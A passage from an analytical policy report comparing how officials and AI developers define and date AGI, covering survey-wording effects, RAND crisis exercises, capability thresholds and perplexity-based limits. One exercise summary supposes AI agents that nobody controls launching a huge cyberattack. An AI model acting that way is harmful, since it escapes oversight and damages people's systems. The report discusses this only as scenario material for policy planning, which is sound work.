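Buchanan is the only official whose claim resembles a developer's forecast in both threshold and date. Two months before Buchanan's interview, Amodei told an audience at Davos that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or between January 2027 and January 2028. That fits within Buchanan's dates, but Amodei's threshold was higher, because Buchanan's system only had to do what a human can do.

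Legg's forecast is probably an even closer match to Buchanan's view, although Legg's deadline is a year earlier. "Quite likely" fairly describes 65%, and something like AGI fairly describes minimal AGI. The resemblance doesn't independently confirm Buchanan's view, because he formed it largely from developers' research.

Von der Leyen's claim matches Anthropic's forecast in its date but not in the capability it predicts. Sarma and colleagues note that in March 2025 Anthropic told the American government it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant something like a building full of Nobel Prize winners. Two months later von der Leyen predicted that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, and the Commission later cited Anthropic's Amodei as one of its sources. If the date did come from Anthropic, somebody replaced the company's threshold with a far lower one.

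The US–China commission's definition of AGI resembles the news agency's description of superintelligence in its article on Wang, since both require AI to outperform the best people at almost everything. Neither the commission nor Wang gave a date, so their timelines can't be compared.

Officials promise a twofold gain from the Genesis Mission within a decade, much less than Hassabis expects from AGI. According to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, he said in June 2026 that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, fitting a century of change into a decade. The officials may be more cautious than he is, or they may not be counting on AGI.

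Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and Sanders's staff extended the warning to most jobs of every kind within ten. The closest match to the Sanders–Casar bill is Brockman's forecast, since the bill would presumably make the AGI he describes illegal. Trump's order contains no forecast to compare, and Sacks was mostly arguing against developers' predictions.

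An official's forecast that matches a developer's may be more accurate than critics of the industry assume. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, a good guess would have been six to 18 months.

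Over this period, a government that relied on superforecasters instead of executives would have received less accurate forecasts. This weakens the argument that officials should distrust a forecast because it came from industry. But a good record over only 18 months doesn't show that developers can predict AGI, particularly when they disagree about whether it already exists. Todd also has some stake in the result, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030.

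### How far wording can move a date

A survey by Grace and colleagues gives striking evidence that the wording of a question affects the dates people forecast. They questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others gave dates for full automation of labour, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about when this would be feasible, not when it would be adopted.

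| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 |

The definitions of high-level machine intelligence and full automation describe nearly the same event, so the difference between them is unlikely to explain the 69-year gap in dates on its own. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence.

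Grace and colleagues found similar gaps in 2016 and 2022, and they don't know what causes them. People who read the word "occupation" may think more about physical work, or about whether employers would really replace everyone, despite the instructions. The questions about full automation also came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and respondents had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about concrete jobs may have made them more cautious. (The largest group of answers was computer and mathematical jobs, which are now among those where AI is strongest.)

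Sarma and colleagues make the gap look easier to explain than it is. In one passage they compare full automation with Müller and Bostrom's definition, which is much easier to meet because machines only have to equal an ordinary person in most professions. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about every task.

Forecast dates can differ even when the definition stays the same. In one expert survey, half the respondents estimated the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given chance of existing, such as 50%. The other half estimated the chance that it would exist by a given year, such as 20 years after the survey. The 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. The date an official quotes from an expert survey therefore depends partly on how the question was asked, and the official usually doesn't know this.

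The abbreviation HLMI also has more than one meaning. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, uses it for *human-level* machine intelligence, which requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Grace and colleagues' definition requires machines to do every task, so two people comparing HLMI forecasts could easily be comparing predictions about different levels of capability.

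None of these figures is now a good guide to when AGI will arrive. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem within 27 years, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI's agents produced a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science.

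### One future, eight verdicts

A hypothetical example shows the effect of definitions more clearly because it keeps the facts fixed. Suppose that in June 2028 a laboratory builds a system that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a typical professional, though the best professionals still outperform it at many of them. Employers and scientists use such systems widely from 2030, and the effects on jobs first appear in official statistics in 2034.

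| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buchanan | True | The system exists seven months before his deadline |
| Von der Leyen | Undecidable | What happens in 2028 doesn't show whether AI had "approached" human reasoning in 2026 |
| US–China commission | Undecidable | The system doesn't beat the sharpest minds, but the commission set no deadline |
| Sacks | Undecidable | A measurable effect on jobs could be small or enormous |
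| Sanders's staff | Almost certainly false | Nearly two-thirds of jobs would have to disappear in less than two years |
| Genesis Mission | Undecidable | Officials never chose a measure of productivity |
| Trump's order | True | AI is Super Intelligence in any future |
| Sanders–Casar bill | True | By its definition, superintelligence exists by 2028 at the latest |

Some of these verdicts are generous or harsh. Buchanan also spoke of "the next couple of years", and if he meant March 2027, he was wrong by more than a year. Sanders's staff wrote "could" and described one potential future, so they can reply that they never predicted it. The bill's sponsors wanted to prevent superintelligence, so they would not want to be proved right.

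The commission and the bill's sponsors both left out a date, but the results differ. Nobody can ever show that a claim that something will eventually exist is false, so the commission could still say in 2060 that AGI was on its way.

To succeed in this imagined future, the Genesis Mission would have to double research productivity by November 2035. If nearly all the improvement came after scientists began using the new systems widely in 2030, productivity would have to grow by more than 12% a year. That would be hard, and whether it had doubled would still depend on what officials chose to count as productivity.

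Now suppose the laboratory finishes its system in June 2029 instead, and everything else stays the same. Buchanan's statement would then be wrong, but the year's delay would not change the verdict on any of the other seven, even though people tend to hear all eight as claims about when AGI is coming.

Legg would miss his deadline in either version of this future, by six months in one and 18 months in the other. That wouldn't prove him wrong, because he left a 35% chance that minimal AGI would take longer, and a single outcome rarely refutes a probability. But if someone gives many probabilities, people can check whether the events given a 65% chance happened about 65% of the time, as they can with weather forecasts.

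### "Two to three years"

The words "two to three years" appear in several of these forecasts, but they refer to different dates:

| Who | When they used the words | What the words meant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, at Davos | January 2025 | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| The people Klein cited to Buchanan | March 2025 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | October 2028 to October 2029 |

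The last two periods don't overlap. Different people were talking about systems with different thresholds, so a minister who heard the phrase in March 2025 and again in October 2026 couldn't fairly conclude either that the experts had stuck to their forecast or that AGI is always two to three years away.

Hassabis's predicted date for AGI has moved closer quickly. In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years, or by April 2031. In June he expected it in three to five years, or between June 2029 and June 2031. By October the latest date in his range was October 2029, 20 months earlier than in June. Kanchwala warns that news outlets disagree about some of Hassabis's earlier figures, but the direction seems clear.

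Amodei forecast the same dates in January 2025 and January 2026. He first said two to three years and then one to two years, and both mean 2027, or January 2028 at the latest. But he changed the threshold from AI that is better than almost all humans to AI at the level of a Nobel Prize winner, and he now adds that it could take much longer.

Officials' statements also become misleading when they are quoted later without their dates. Quoting Buchanan's "next couple of years" today without the date of the interview makes his forecast seem nearly two years later than it was.

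### Disagreements that definitions don't explain

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions cause only some of the disagreement about AGI. Even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Definitions don't fully explain the differences between forecasts, because people with stricter definitions don't always give later dates. In April 2025 Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of *Wired*, compared several well-known forecasts in a column for the *Taipei Times*. Elon Musk meant AI that is "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it within a couple of years. Hassabis meant AI that thinks like a person in all respects, and thought it was at least five to ten years away. Musk's threshold was at least as high as Hassabis's but his date was much earlier, so he must have expected faster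 progress or been less careful.

Buchanan and Gary Marcus also disagreed about the facts. Marcus accepted Buchanan's definition of AGI but put the chance of AI meeting it within two to three years at almost zero. Their slightly different deadlines and Buchanan's qualifier "something like" explain only part of this disagreement.

Sarma and colleagues say that arguably the central question in AGI forecasting is whether developers can reach AGI by giving today's kind of model more computing power and data, or whether they need a fundamentally new approach. People who think scaling is enough point to the trend lines that persuaded Buchanan. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on the methods behind today's AI, argue that language models don't understand how the world works and can't plan, and that making them larger won't fix this. Better definitions can't settle the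 question. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence would come from testing whether much larger models can handle kinds of problem new to them, or only do better on familiar ones.

The Millennium Prize problems are a cleaner example, because mathematicians stated them precisely and can check proposed proofs. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. Differing definitions couldn't explain that gap, since all the experts were forecasting the same event.

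OpenAI's computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem settled the question. An event with a 30% chance happens fairly often, so the doubters may have been unlucky as well as too cautious. But nobody had to argue about what the experts had been forecasting, because the problem was precisely stated and software could check the proof.

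## Whether the vagueness changes decisions, and what could replace it

Vagueness about AGI does little harm if officials would make the same decision under any definition of the term. The best evidence on this comes from RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which officials and experts act out a crisis meeting. Rich Girven of RAND wrote in late 2025 that his team had run them 52 times over the previous year, using nine scenarios.

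### A crisis meeting about AGI

*Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security. They face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. After the players discuss what to recommend, an expert tells them how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

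RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. Predd and colleagues first told players that, according to American intelligence, the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to get AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American AI company announced that it had passed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

Six runs at RAND's usual group size would involve 60 to 96 players, many of whom were probably not officials. In the four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

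Sarma and colleagues later wrote that players' recommendations "varied dramatically" with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. RAND's summary of Two Moonshots supports the main point in milder terms, reporting that the recommendations depended on how much time players thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. The summary gives no figures, so it is hard to judge whether "dramatically" is fair.

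For example, a player who thinks of AGI as software that does office work about as well as a typical employee may expect years of gradual adoption after the company's announcement, and recommend hearings. Another player may think of AGI as a system that can design better versions of itself, conclude that the country has weeks, and recommend putting soldiers around the company's data centres that night.

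The exercises don't prove that definitions caused the differences, though, because players brought their own. Someone who already wanted to race China may have preferred a definition that made racing sensible. RAND could test this by assigning definitions at random. Half the groups could use Senator Rounds's definition (AI with the potential to match people on most cognitive tasks), and the other half could use the US–China commission's (AI that beats the sharpest minds at everything).

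Some of the disagreement would probably remain even with a shared definition, which wouldn't settle whether falling behind China or unsafe AI is the worse danger. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or slow down Chinese progress, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

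In the Robot Insurgency scenario, players' advice depended on who had launched a huge cyberattack: China, terrorists or AI agents that nobody controlled. Good investigators might be able to find that out. In Two Moonshots, investigators couldn't have told the players whether the company really had AGI until the players agreed on what AGI was. But investigators could have told them what the system was able to do, and the players did want the government to be able to check companies' technical claims.

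### Should officials stop using the word?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field. Two of the six problems they describe also apply to governments. The first is that no result can count against a goal that nobody has specified. The second, which they call "generality debt", is that people can use the promise of a very general tool to put off hard decisions. A health minister who expects AGI to shorten hospital waiting lists may feel less need to decide this year between more nurses and more scanners.

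They would replace AGI with many specific goals. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is worthy but even harder to measure than AGI.

The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about existing AI. It also calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", and gives the example of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people weren't going to solve climate change anyway and AI might.

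The institute's historical example supports its case less well. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, an ambitious AI programme justified partly by fear of Japan. The programme failed to meet its own goals. But the term AGI was not yet in fashion, which suggests that governments can make this mistake without it. The Genesis Mission's officials have also made enormous promises without using the term.

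A precise definition can serve companies just as well as a vague one. The AI Now Institute cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Profits are easy to measure, but a company might reach that figure with a system that is just very good at selling advertisements.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI's supporters keep money and attention flowing by making promises about a future too distant and undefined for anyone to check now. By contrast, everyone can tell if a narrowly defined technology such as insulin fails. The argument fits the US–China commission's undated race to AGI well. It doesn't fit Shane Legg's forecast, which also uses the term but gives a date and a probability. So the lack of a date or a test seems to do more harm than the term itself.

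Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, raises a deeper objection, predicting that better evidence about what AI can do won't by itself end the argument about AGI. Aguilera Briones thinks AGI shares several features of the concepts that the philosopher W. B. Gallie called "essentially contested", such as some in politics and art. People keep arguing about these concepts however much they know, because applying the word is partly a way of praising something.

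To illustrate this, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it by six kinds of definition:

| What the definition measures | Does the claim hold? |
| --- | --- |
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Work taken over from people | Unclear without evidence from the labour market |
| Position on a graded scale of capabilities | No |
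| A full profile of human mental abilities | No |
| How efficiently a system learns new skills | No |
| Nothing, because the term is too confused to use | No answer |

Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and acknowledges that others need to repeat it. Some of the answers may already be out of date. In 2025 the best competition entry solved 24% of the private problems in ARC-AGI, a test of learning new skills, but OpenAI's Astra has since done far better on a newer version.

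More evidence could therefore bring many of these definitions closer together, even if they never fully match. A system that surpassed the best humans at everything, including learning, would satisfy nearly all of them. The choice of definition matters most when AI is far ahead of people at some things and behind them at others, as it is now.

### Preparing without a definition

Other people argue that governments can't afford to wait for a definition. In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry and research met at the US Capitol to discuss AGI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), speakers defined it in three very different ways:

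- as millions of programmers, limited only by computing power
- as "deception machines" that leave governments unsure what is true
- as a system that can "automate the process of automation" by speeding up AI research

The participants broadly agreed that this ambiguity makes it harder for policymakers to assess risks. Even so, they agreed that governments should take "no-regrets" steps, which would be useful whether AGI came soon, late or never. The federation's list of options includes government experts who can test models independently, plans for AI crises, and a trusted channel for companies to share information about new risks. All of these would be useful whichever speaker's definition was right. (The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, co-hosted the meeting and paid for it, so people who think AGI is a distraction may have been scarce.)

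Canada has also begun to prepare. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a full-day exercise that CIGI held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AGI with planning for a war over Taiwan, which defence officials do without agreeing on how likely such a war is. The comparison is only partly right, because everyone knows roughly what an invasion of Taiwan would look like. Preparing for AGI is more like preparing for "serious trouble in Asia", which is a good reason to repair ships and call allies but is too vague to justify opening fire.

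A term as vague as "AGI" is good enough to justify cheap steps that would help in most futures, but not drastic ones that are hard to reverse, such as taking over a company or attacking a foreign data centre. In Two Moonshots, some players recommended aggressive responses that would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. A president should want something more specific than "AGI" before agreeing to such a response.

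### Events that would show AI had changed

One replacement is a list of events that would make a government reconsider its plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for the automation of more than half of AI research and for AI systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, though neither event would prove that AGI had arrived.

The software trigger doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. Sarma and colleagues report METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Reaching two working weeks, or about 80 hours, would require that task length to double four times. A government that required 99% success would probably wait much longer for its trigger than one that accepted 50%. Either government would also have to decide whether "several weeks" means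 a person's time or the machine's, since a large team of agents may finish in a weekend what would take an engineer a month.

The research trigger is harder to observe because the research happens inside companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard observing it can be, even for evaluators with unusually good access. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of it was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

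We also couldn't work out how much of the research is automated from how much AI speeds it up. By Amdahl's law, research would go twice as fast if AI did half the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace. It would also go twice as fast if AI did all the work at twice the human pace.

Companies could publish the share of their AI research that AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track this share, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to give outside evaluators access to check them. Publishing the share would help a lot, but someone would still have to decide what to count. If AI wrote 90% of a laboratory's code while people chose every experiment, the laboratory could report that AI did most of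 the research or very little of it.

### Dangerous abilities

A government can also watch for particular dangers instead of general intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that require stronger safeguards when a model can do certain things, such as give serious help with biological weapons.

This suits security agencies, because AI can gain dangerous abilities long before AGI arrives. *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Officials in such a pandemic could close airports without first settling whether the AI that designed the virus was AGI.

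But these thresholds cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, and the companies mostly write their own and judge whether their models have crossed them. How dangerous an ability is also depends on everyone else's defences. Sarma and colleagues point out that what matters in cybersecurity is whether AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders, and testing the model alone can't show that.

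Replacements for the term can be vague too. The Federation of American Scientists suggests watching for systems that "contribute meaningfully" to military or strategic decisions. A chatbot that summarises a report for an officer before a meeting might already qualify. A list of dangerous abilities would also be of little use to a labour minister, because software that does bookkeeping cheaply isn't dangerous in this sense.

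### A single number

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, a numerical measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

A language model reads a text and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, these are "tokens", which are often parts of words.) If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then:

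loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

Better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, which is the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely words.

Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other methods mainly put it to use. He published OpenAI's own figures, even though they show competitors where the company stands. He proposes that companies adopt common limits based on these and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards before each step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits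 on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Perplexity has a practical advantage over the thresholds in the Sanders–Casar bill, which a company might cross without knowing until training was over. A company can predict a model's perplexity fairly well in advance, so it would have a good idea of whether it was about to cross a perplexity limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws that so impressed Ben Buchanan, and that paper measured the same quantity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit:

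- It misses much of what makes models capable. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve science problems and write code.
- It is easy to game.
- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, since they could use that to make a model more capable without approaching the limit.

The third drawback seems the most serious, because companies could obey the limit and still build the systems it was meant to prevent.

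Kaplan also gave evidence against thresholds based on computing power, the older numerical measure. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at that number, so a government that still relied on it would have missed those models.

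In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. That seems right for companies that want to slow down together. Perplexity would be much less useful to a minister speaking to the public, because nobody knows what perplexity a model needs to replace an accountant.

Another number, which compares AI with a well-educated adult, comes closer to what the public wants to know. Sarma and colleagues describe a definition of AGI by Dan Hendrycks and others that scores AI in ten areas of human intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. But a total can hide a serious weakness. If the ten areas counted equally, a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything it had learned the day before.

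### Questions for an official who says AGI is near

A reporter or legislator can ask these without first agreeing on a definition:

1. **What will AI be able to do by then that it can't do today?** This also works if the official calls it superintelligence or "SI".
2. **Will it do that as well as an average worker, or as well as the best?**
3. **Will it exist in a laboratory, or will my constituents be using it at work?**
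4. **How likely is that, out of 100?** An official who refuses to give a number can at least say whether it is more likely than not.
5. **Who told you, and do they sell AI?** If the answer is yes, ask whether anyone in government has tested the claim.
6. **Who will decide whether it has happened?** If the answer is the company that built the system, ask who can check.
7. **What would make you say you were wrong?**
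8. **What would you do differently if you thought it was 20 years away?** Von der Leyen would probably have asked for the same flexible budget. An official who would change nothing doesn't need the forecast, and one who would change a great deal should have good answers to the other seven questions.
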